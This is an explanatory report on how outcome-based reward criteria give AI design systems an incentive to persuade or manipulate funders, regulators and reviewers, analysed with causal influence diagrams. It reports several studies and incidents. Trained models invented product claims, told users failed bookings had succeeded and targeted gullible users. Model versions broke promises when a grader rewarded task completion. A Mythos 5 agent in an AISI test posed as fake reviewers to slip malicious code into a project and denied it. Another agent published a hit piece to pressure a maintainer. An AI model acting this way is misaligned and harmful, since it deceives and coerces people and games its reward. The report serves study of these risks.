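# Outcome-Based Success Criteria and the Incentive to Influence the People Who Carry Out AI Designs

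## What the system is rewarded for, and who stands between a design and its result

AI systems now design drug molecules, write software and draw up business plans, and people carry out much of what these systems propose. Investors pay for the work, regulators check it, engineers build it, and doctors or plant operators put it to use. Anyone who trains such a system must choose a success criterion, a rule for deciding which of its proposals count as good. Many of the obvious rules depend on the decisions of the people who fund, check, build or use the design, so a system trained under one of them can score higher either by improving the proposal or by winning those people over.

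Suppose a company trains a system to design drugs and rewards it each time a regulator approves one. The system can raise its chance of reward by designing a better drug. It can also write a more persuasive application for the same drug or, if it can send messages, send a well-judged one to a wavering investor. The company did not ask for persuasion, but the system receives the same reward for an approval however it was obtained.

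*Reward* here is just the number that the success criterion assigns to the result of the system's output. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. The algorithm uses only this number, not the reason it was high. If applications that play down a side effect win approval more often, training will make playing down side effects more common.

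In this report, a *design* is any plan, specification or recommendation that an AI system produces and others carry out. An *implementer* is anyone whose decision or work stands between a design and its result, such as a funder, a regulator, an engineer or a software maintainer. Real projects have many implementers.

### From molecule to patient

Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that commonly kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), reports that one AI program picked a protein called TNIK as the target and another generated and refined a molecule to block it. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, says the target was chosen at the end of 2019. He told reporters that AI can take a project from nothing to a candidate molecule in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with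 the speed of traffic".

Many people stand between the design and its result. Managers had to pick this disease over the others in which TNIK might matter. Chemists had to make the molecule, and volunteers had to take it in a first safety trial. The biotechnology news service GEN reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to give permission before the American Phase II trial could start. In China, doctors at 22 sites recruited 71 patients for a Phase IIa trial, a small early test of safety and effect. Insilico's managers then chose to skip the larger mid-stage trial that often follows and go straight to Phase III in China. They did so while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, so investors were assessing the drug on the same early results.

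Approval usually rests on a large Phase III trial. Insilico announced the start of its Phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026. The trial compares the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, at about 50 hospitals. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives a schedule of a little over four years from then to approval, with the last patient enrolled by November 2028, first results by December 2029, an application to the regulator by March 2030 and approval by September 2030. Even after approval, insurers and health services must agree to pay for the drug, doctors must prescribe it, and patients must keep taking it.

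On that plan, nearly eleven years separate the choice of target from approval. A company could hardly train a system on a reward that arrives so late, so it would be tempted to use an earlier one, such as an investor's decision to fund the next trial, an expert's rating of the proposal, or a forecast of approval. The first two are again judgments by people, who have seen less evidence than the regulator eventually will. A long chain of steps therefore gives less protection than one might hope, because the reward may just come to depend on an implementer who is easier to persuade.

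### From drawing to power station

A current example of the reactor chain is in Kemmerer, Wyoming, where TerraPower is building a type of sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium. Unlike rentosertib, which came out of AI software, Natrium is a conventional engineering project, but an AI-designed reactor would need the same consents.

TerraPower's backers, including Bill Gates, had to pay for the design work. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reported that the preparation took five years of engineering and a million staff hours. The company compared several Wyoming sites and chose one near a coal-fired plant so that it could use the existing power infrastructure, WyoFile reported. It applied to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in March 2024. In January 2025, Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council approved the parts of the project that the NRC does not regulate,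 according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. NRC staff spent about 18 months on the safety review. In March 2026 the commissioners voted unanimously to grant a construction permit, the agency's first for a commercial reactor in ten years, according to the NRC (2026). Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reported that construction officially began in April.

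TerraPower still has no permission to run the plant. The commissioners stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design", Power Magazine reported, and the company plans to apply for a separate operating licence in 2027 or early 2028. Other developers can instead apply for a combined licence, which the NRC has offered since 1989 and which covers both construction and operation, with conditions.

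A licence does not oblige anyone to spend money, though. In January 2017 the NRC listed the William States Lee III station among the projects holding a combined licence, and that September the utility, Duke Energy, announced it was cancelling the plant. Two reactors at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina were also licensed, and were under construction when their owners abandoned them. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, a page from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, puts the amount already spent at nearly $10 billion.

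### Approved, built, works

People often call a project a success without distinguishing whether it was approved, was built, or works, but a success criterion has to separate these three outcomes. The Lee station won approval, but nobody built it. The Kemmerer plant is under construction, although the regulator has not yet approved its operation. Approval and construction are evidence about whether a design works, but they do not settle the question. Every committee could approve rentosertib, and the drug could still disappoint. AJMC reported that the investigators who ran the drug's Phase IIa trial called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients. *AI Meets IPF* recounts that several other drugs for the same disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

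It may seem that the cure is to reward the system only when its design works. That helps, but less than it appears to. Let *a* be the probability that the implementers carry a design through, and *q* the probability that it works if they do. A system rewarded for "built" expects a reward of *a*. Quality counts only so far as the implementers can detect it. A system rewarded for "works" expects

*a* × *q*,

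because a reactor that nobody builds never runs. Put in some invented numbers. With *a* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, the expected reward is 0.10. Better engineering that lifts *q* to 0.6 brings it to 0.12. Better salesmanship that lifts *a* to 0.4 brings it to 0.20, with no change to the design at all. In this example the system gains five times as much from the salesmanship, and it gains something from salesmanship whenever *q* is above zero. Careful regulators and investors do tie *a* to *q*, which is the purpose of trials and safety reviews. They tie it imperfectly, and the gap is what a persuasive system can exploit.

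### Three kinds of criterion

An *outcome-based criterion* rewards the system according to what happens in the world after its design is released. "Approved", "built" and "works" are all outcome-based.

A *design-based criterion* rewards the system according to a check of the design itself, whether or not anyone funds or adopts it. For a drug, the check might be a laboratory test of how tightly the molecule binds to TNIK. For a reactor, it might be a simulation of the core temperature after a pump fails. The *verifier* is the person, test, simulation or program that checks the design and determines the reward. The verifier is also the weak point of this kind of criterion. The system can't persuade a binding test, but the test covers only a small part of what makes a good drug. An expert reviewer can judge much more, but is a person the system might influence.

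*Counterfactual evaluation* scores a design by what would have happened if its author's words had not influenced the people involved. For instance, an evaluator might ask whether a panel that never saw the system's cover letter would have picked the same molecule, and how patients would then have fared. Nobody can observe the answer directly once the letter has gone out, so the evaluator has to estimate it or arrange for the letter to go unread in some cases.

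### Incentives, learned goals and instructions

Whether a training signal creates an incentive to influence people depends on the scoring rule, so developers can check for one before training by asking whether such influence would raise the score. A system trained under that rule will not necessarily exploit the incentive. It may be too weak to find the strategy, or training may never have happened to produce an example of it.

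A learned goal is a property of the trained system. Rewarding approvals might produce a system that aims at good drugs, since good drugs tend to win approval, or one that aims at approval by any route. The two systems could behave identically throughout training and behave differently later, when they meet an official they could mislead.

A goal can also come from a prompt, the written instructions a user gives a system after training. A user might write "Get this application approved by June," and the system may pursue that goal even if its training never rewarded approval.

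In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by language models (AI systems that produce text), Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish three reasons a model may produce persuasive or deceptive text. Its original training text contained many examples, later training rewarded such text directly, or an instruction called for it. In the first case, no one needs to have rewarded persuasion. A well-chosen success criterion therefore removes a reason for training to strengthen manipulative habits, but it does not erase habits learned from human writing or control what an operator types into the prompt.

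### Honest persuasion and manipulation

Implementers need reasons, so influencing them is not in itself a problem. A regulator cannot judge a molecule without an account of the evidence, and a good design may go unused if nobody explains it. Jones and Bergen define rational persuasion as open appeal to reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. They class deception as manipulation through false beliefs, and treat coercion as separate from persuasion. That last distinction matters little for an implementer under pressure from an AI system, so *manipulation* here means, somewhat more broadly, influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person rather than by giving true and relevant reasons.

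Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where the line may not be sharp. Rentosertib's early results are an example. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. An honest summary would add that the trial mainly tested safety, that it split 71 patients among four groups, with about 18 in each, and that 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. A summary with only the two figures would contain no false statement and would probably raise more money. An outcome-based criterion that rewards funding gives the higher score to whichever summary raises more.

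### Where the question came from

This worry predates current AI systems. In the early 1990s, some writers hoped to keep a very capable AI safe by confining it and examining what it produced. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied what they called an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow system was hard to control, because its answers affect the world once somebody follows them. Later work on such question-answering systems produced the idea of counterfactual evaluation.

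*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for the research organisation Ought, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum by how their trainers score them. Trainers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole against final results, while a process-based system is built from steps that a human can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning at each step. The essay uses the example of a business adviser, but the same distinction easily applies to systems that design drugs or reactors. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns that followed its decisions, whereas a process-based one learns to imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor beforehand, after a thorough evaluation with the help of AI tools. A system between the two might imitate such decisions but use predicted long-term results to choose among those that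 look equally good.

They preferred process for two reasons. Results for long-range tasks are expensive or impossible to collect, as the rentosertib timetable shows. And capable systems will eventually game any measure of results, by "compromising sensors, corrupting institutions" or any other means easier than doing the job. They acknowledged that training the whole system against results will almost always do better on any single measure. They hoped that advanced process-based systems would reject changes that made their own parts harder to understand. One reader replied under the essay that the people maintaining such a system would have little reason to keep that rule once results were at stake. The reader seems to be right, at least where companies compete on results.

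Their spectrum does not match the kinds of criterion defined above exactly. One of their examples of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a program that learned Go and chess from the results of its games, but no implementer stands between its move and its score, so it has nobody to influence. A process-based adviser, however, relies at every step on what looks good to a human supervisor. Whether a system can gain by influencing people depends on whether a human decision lies anywhere on the path from its output to its reward, and that path has to be traced separately for each criterion.

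## How to find where a success criterion rewards influence over people

An evaluator can find where a success criterion rewards influence over people by drawing a diagram with the system's output at one end and its reward at the other. Between them, the evaluator lists everything that could affect the reward, including properties of the design, test results, people's decisions and whatever happens once the design is in use. The evaluator draws an arrow from one item to another wherever changing the first would directly change the second, then follows the arrows from the output and marks every human decision on a route to the reward. The system may be able to score higher by changing what somebody decides at any of the marked points.

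The design and its accompanying text should be listed as separate items because they affect people in different ways. A molecule affects a regulator mostly through trial results, while a cover letter can affect an investor within hours.

Some arrows are easy to miss because nobody wrote them into the scoring rule. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. They argue that even if training uses only short-term measures, a company's repeated retraining and tuning might favour versions that manipulate users over the long term, because those versions make more money. A drug company could do something similar by accident if it scored every molecule with a laboratory binding test, but trained three versions of its system and kept the one whose proposals raised the most funding.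 Investors would then help decide which version the company keeps, so the diagram would need an arrow from their decisions to the reward.

### The test for a control incentive

The sheet of paper is a rough *causal influence diagram*, a graph used to work out which things a decision-maker could gain by changing. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw decisions as squares, other events as circles, and utilities (the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximise) as diamonds. Here the square is the system's output and the diamond is its reward. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides. The arrows must not form a loop.

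*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive. A system has one over a variable if it can affect its reward through that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining two copies of the system's decision, one of which affects the world only through that variable. In the drug case, suppose the investor receives a different cover letter while everyone else responds to the original. If this changes the expected reward, the system has a control incentive over the investor's decision.

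Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the exact definition. Let *X* be the variable and *U* the total reward. Let *X′* be the value that *X* would have taken under some alternative decision, and let *U′* be the reward if *X* took that value while everything else responded to the decision actually made. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an output from the available information, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected reward. There is a control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some situation *s* can arise, and some alternative decision exists, for which

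E[*U′* | *s*] ≠ E[*U* | *s*].

E stands for expected value. The difference will often be a loss, because the policy is already optimal and part of its success comes from how it changed *X*.

The test can be applied without knowing the probabilities. A control incentive on *X* is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. As Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, the result is most useful for ruling incentives out. No set of probabilities can produce a control incentive without a path, but when there is a path, the real probabilities may still not produce one. For example, if an investor would fund the trial whatever the letter contained, the AI has no incentive to influence the investor through the letter, even if a cautious analyst has drawn an arrow between them.

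An older definition, the intervention incentive, covered anything the system would gain by controlling, even if it had no means of doing so. Carey and Langlois's paper points out that, on that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. The newer test also requires a path from the system's decision to the variable. A drug-design system would score more approvals if more patients were willing to join trials, but it has no control incentive over their willingness as long as its output never reaches them. It would have one if the company asked it to write the recruitment leaflet, because patients would then read its output.

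Paths from a person to the reward that pass through the system's own later decision need separate treatment. Suppose the system asks a toxicologist for an opinion and then revises its molecule, and the toxicologist has no other effect on the score. Everitt and Hutter class this as an incentive for better information. The system gains from an accurate answer and has no incentive to get a flattering one.

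The test is reliable only if the arrows are correct, and past data may not show which arrows are correct. Carey gives two small models that produce identical data under every policy. In one, the reward is the decision plus a second variable that copies the decision. In the other, the reward is twice the decision. Only the first has a control incentive on the second variable. For the same reason, if good drugs nearly always win approval, a company's records may look much the same whether it pays for approval or for quality, so the analyst has to read the scoring rule to find out which one it rewards.

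By 2024, Carey could point to only a handful of practical uses of these methods, and thought one reason was that they require causal knowledge developers often lack. I think setting a success criterion is a relatively favourable case, because the developer chooses what the criterion depends on, and so determines the last link in the causal diagram.

### The drug example under three criteria

The first case is a reward for approval. The company intended the molecule to affect the trial results, the results to affect the regulator, and the regulator's decision to set the reward. But the cover letter also affects the investor, whose money the trial needs, and the text of the application affects the regulator directly, so both people get a mark. The hospital doctors also get one if the system's words help persuade them to recruit patients.

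A reward for a drug that works is closer to what the company cares about, but it puts more people on the path to the reward. The investor and the regulator are still marked, and the prescribing doctors, insurers and patients are now marked too.

If the success criterion is a laboratory binding test, the path runs from the system's output to the molecule, to the measured binding, to the reward. The investor may still read a persuasive letter and act on it, but no arrow leads from the investor to the reward. Carey distinguishes influence that earns reward from influence that is only a side effect, and the letter's influence is now a side effect. If the company replaces the test with a panel of chemists who read the system's summary, the chemists get a mark on the diagram because their judgment affects the reward.

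Counterfactual evaluation removes a different arrow, the one from the real funding panel's choice to the score. The panel may still read the letter. Carey works through a similar change to a recommender system. When the system is rewarded for actual clicks, it has a control incentive over its users' opinions. That incentive disappears if it is rewarded instead for the clicks that users would have made after seeing only inert posts, though it still gains by finding posts that such users would like. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this idea to any "delicate" variable that a system should not try to control. Somebody still has to estimate the counterfactual result, and if that person reads the letter, it can again affect the score through them.

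### How much each route pays

The graph shows where an incentive can exist, but the analyst needs at least rough numbers to estimate its size. The expected reward for a working result is again the chance of implementation times the chance that the design works. If these are 0.20 and 0.30, the expected reward is 0.06.

The system can spend its effort on improving the design or on persuading people to implement it. Improving the design would raise the chance that it works from 0.30 to 0.40. Persuasion would raise the chance that people implement it from 0.20 to 0.50 without changing the design. For simplicity, assume that implementers do not notice the better design, and that any verifier measures quality perfectly and ignores persuasion.

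| What earns the point | Expected reward at the start | After better design work | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A working result | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Verified quality | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When the reward is for approval, persuasion earns 0.30 and design work earns nothing. Persuasion also earns more when the reward is for working results, at 0.09 compared with 0.02 for design work. Design work is the better choice only when the reward is for verified quality.

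The first assumption is strong, since competent implementers do notice quality. If the better design also raises the chance of implementation to 0.25, the expected reward for a working result is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, still less than the 0.15 from persuasion. If implementers didn't notice quality at all, design work would have to raise the chance that the design works to 0.75 to match persuasion.

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, raising either one raises the reward by the same proportion. Persuasion multiplies the reward by 2.5 here, while design work multiplies it by 1.33. The gap is large because implementation was already unlikely. If implementers carried out 80% of designs, even perfect persuasion could multiply the reward by only 1.25. So the incentive deserves most attention where the implementers are sceptical, which is also where their scepticism is most likely to be useful.

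When an AI is rewarded for working results, it gains more from persuading people to implement its designs as those designs get better. Raising the chance of implementation by 0.30 adds 0.09 to the expected reward if the design works 30% of the time, and 0.27 if it works 90% of the time.

### From incentive to behaviour

Everitt and Hutter treat incentives as a guide to how systems behave in the limit of increasing capability. Real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. Carroll and colleagues say a system may not act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settles on a decent strategy without finding the best one.

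The system must first be able to change people's decisions without more effort than the change is worth. It also needs a way to communicate with them. A program that returns only a molecular structure in a fixed format has far less opportunity to influence people than one that answers an investor's emails for six months. Carroll and colleagues add that long horizons make manipulation easier, since a system can shift a person's views gradually over many exchanges.

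The model then has to come across the strategy during training. This is probably easy for language models, because they have already learned so much about persuasion from human writing. A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, suggests that varied training also favours habits that help across many tasks. Working out what the scorer likes is one such habit.

The last condition is enough optimisation, for which there is direct evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other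 claimed the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also rose on average during the run, while the influence of other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. The study is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because it included no investor or regulator to persuade. Still, more training made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the source of reward.

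The effect of describing an incentive in the prompt can depend on the model and the setting. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six language models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In a bargaining game, two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each said it valued them. When the rules imposed a penalty larger than any possible gain from lying, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, hardly changed. In four other settings, the prompt only restated or scaled up a goal that the model already had, and behaviour changed little on average.

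Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive is not enough to make a model act on it. That seems right on average but too strong as a rule, because in their email-sorting task Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded clearly to the stated incentive, while the other four models barely did. The models' rankings in one setting also barely predicted their rankings in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. A company that wants to know how its system writes to investors will therefore have to test it on letters to investors.

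### Honest and dishonest influence get the same mark

A causal influence diagram would show a mark on the regulator whether the system explained a side effect clearly or buried it in an appendix. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness (how far people are unaware of the attempt to change them) and harm. The diagram deals directly only with incentives.

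Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which would make the marks sufficient evidence of it. Carroll and colleagues think this definition is too broad. A program that puts maths exercises in a helpful order is meant to change what students believe. An honest project may therefore have many marks on its diagram. Even when a diagram has no marks, the AI may still have picked up manipulative habits from human writing.

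Which of the two happens depends largely on whether the truth would win the person over. The sales setting in Zaman and colleagues' experiments gives some support for this. A model acting as a seller answered five factual questions from a scripted buyer, and the experimenters compared each answer with the product's true specification. Product quality affected the rate of false or misleading answers more than three times as strongly as whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation. An honest answer helps sell a good product but ends the sale of a defective one. A drug-design system whose success criterion is regulatory approval is in much the same position, so the marks matter most for its weakest designs and for claims that the regulator cannot check.

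### When the verifier is a person

A design-based criterion removes the investor from the path but adds the verifier. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in an essay on human feedback, point out that raters must see a system's behaviour before scoring it, so the behaviour can influence the score through them. Giving the rater an AI adviser leaves the rater on the path and adds the adviser. Tools that inspect the system's internal workings have the same problem, because the system could gain by making those workings misleading. Advisers and inspection tools may make deception much harder, but they do not remove the incentive to deceive.

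If a human reviewer replaces the perfect verifier in the example, a slanted report might raise the chance of a pass from 0.30 to 0.45. Slanting the report then gains 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the better design, so the criterion again favours persuasion. Switching to a reviewer can still be worthwhile, because a developer cannot choose the regulator but can choose the reviewer, withhold the cover letter, or assign part of the job to a laboratory test.

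Replacing the reviewer with a program that forecasts approval can still reward influence over regulators, even though the causal diagram has no arrow from the regulator's future decision to the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in a common training method, where one program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them by predicting the reward. The actor has no control incentive over the world under the single-decision test, yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned what brings reward. A program trained on past approvals will likewise have learned what persuades regulators, including any phrasing that persuaded them for bad reasons. The same caution applies to methods such as MONA, which score a step before anyone has acted on it.

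Sometimes one body is both implementer and verifier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, examines a reactor's safety and decides whether anyone may build it. A company that rewards its AI system for winning a permit is therefore rewarding approval, even if it calls the criterion design-based because experts check the design. A misleading safety report that persuaded the Commission would earn the reward and get the reactor built, with no separate verdict to expose it. The company could instead send the design to reviewers who have no say in the permit and base the score only on their verdict. The system would then have an incentive to influence those reviewers, but the company could control what they read.

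## What AI systems have done when a task depended on other people's consent

No published experiment seems to have rewarded an AI system for getting a real drug approved or a real reactor built, and then checked what it told the officials. The nearest direct tests use small models that researchers trained on the choices of simulated customers, voters and users. These experiments vary the reward, so they can show whether rewarding agreement makes a model less honest. In three other cases, AI agents, which are models that use a computer and act over many steps, had goals that required real people's consent. These cases show how the agents pursued their goals, but provide little evidence about which training reward, if any, caused the behaviour.

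### Training on a simulated audience's votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, the model read a description of an electronics product and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers with different life stories, each of whom commented on two pitches and picked one. The pitch with the most votes became a training example. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, one with candidates' biographies and simulated voters, the other with news articles and simulated social media users.

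The customers saw only the pitches, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing a feature. The reward depended almost entirely on approval, because nobody had to use the product, though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

After the models were trained, GPT-4o compared messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles with the source material and flagged the false ones. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

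| Task | Model | Gain | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest rise was in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama became more truthful in the same task as it became more popular. In the elections task, populist rhetoric increased in both models by two to three percentage points.

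The sales result is the most relevant here because a sales pitch resembles a letter to an investor, but it is much weaker than the figures in the abstract suggest. Those figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. Training Llama on votes alone raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. Training it with text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%. Even that 14% rise amounts to only three or four pitches. GPT-4o checked each set three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's.

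Most of the extra sales must have come from something other than flagged falsehoods. If every flagged pitch from the trained Llama had won, instead of half of them, the win rate would have risen by about 1.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. Much of the rest may be explained by better writing or by vague praise that is hard to call false, such as "high-quality materials" for a watch case whose description named no material.

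El and Zou also ran the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Llama's sales misrepresentation rose more with this audience, from 2.4% to 3.6% under text feedback, while election disinformation did not change on average. They compared the trained models with untrained ones, rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so further training of any kind might account for part of the increases.

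Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The gain in appeal carried over to human readers, but the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed a false claim. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. A regulator with the trial data can detect fabrications much more easily than a shopper can.

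### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found much larger changes. Their simulated users often rated a bad answer higher than a good one. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to these users, trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, and repeated the process. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

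In one setting, the model tried to make a booking and received an error that the user could not see, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

Another setting more closely resembles that of a system that needs people to carry out its designs. A simulated user was undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. Users who went ahead had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model received more reward if they acted, and it learned to leave out the risks. An investor deciding whether to fund a doubtful molecule could be in a similar position if the system is rewarded when the money arrives, years before the molecule fails.

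The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable to this kind of influence. The model learned to pick them out and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In one pair of test conversations, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. In its notes, the model described one as independent and the other as gullible. It praised the first for facing the problem and told the second that his staff and family were to blame.

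Those notes were an unusually plain clue, but similar targeting appeared in follow-up experiments with subtler clues, in which half of the users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will score it. By contrast, a system that had exchanged emails with an investor for months would have a lot of information about that investor.

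The safeguards tested gave mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. In another safeguard, a second model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

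The researchers had instructed the users in these experiments to reward bad answers, so the results show that training can find and exploit such a weakness but don't measure how common it is among real people. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human evaluators' feedback learned to convince people of wrong answers. They found no more harm when they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training.

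### Fake reviewers for a code change

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a long task and internet access, neither of which the two training experiments had provided. The task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained effort.

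That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the endorsement so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It later added a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

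The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI does not think this error fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

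AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the episode was a fictional test. iTnews reported passages in which the agent considered whether the episode was real or a test. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts itself.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained the behaviour simply: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Hacking often involves deceiving people, so her explanation also covers the fake reviewer. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety research company Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers have now taken unauthorised routes that looked useful, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Both are probably right, since the prompt supplied the goal and the models'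 safety training did not stop them from deceiving bystanders to pursue it. In its account, AISI does not trace the behaviour to any particular training reward.

The agent seems to have chosen the project by mistake, and the project had no connection with the challenge. Winning over its maintainer would not have helped solve the challenge, so the control incentive test would correctly have found no incentive to influence the maintainer. Anyone who uses an accurate causal diagram to look for incentives can therefore miss people whom an agent might pressure because it misunderstands its task.

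### An article about a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he declined its code. Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution.

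According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched through his past work and personal information and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The article included some invented details. Willison reported that the agent posted a link to it in the discussion of its proposal, with the demand "Judge the code, not the coder". The agent later apologised.

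Shambaugh took the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It may also have been an imitation of how people behave online after a rejection. Either way, it pressured an implementer without giving him any new reason to think the code was good.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator described the project as a social experiment in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

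The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back and not stand down when it was right. They also told it not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file itself, and Shambaugh reports that the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared or changed.

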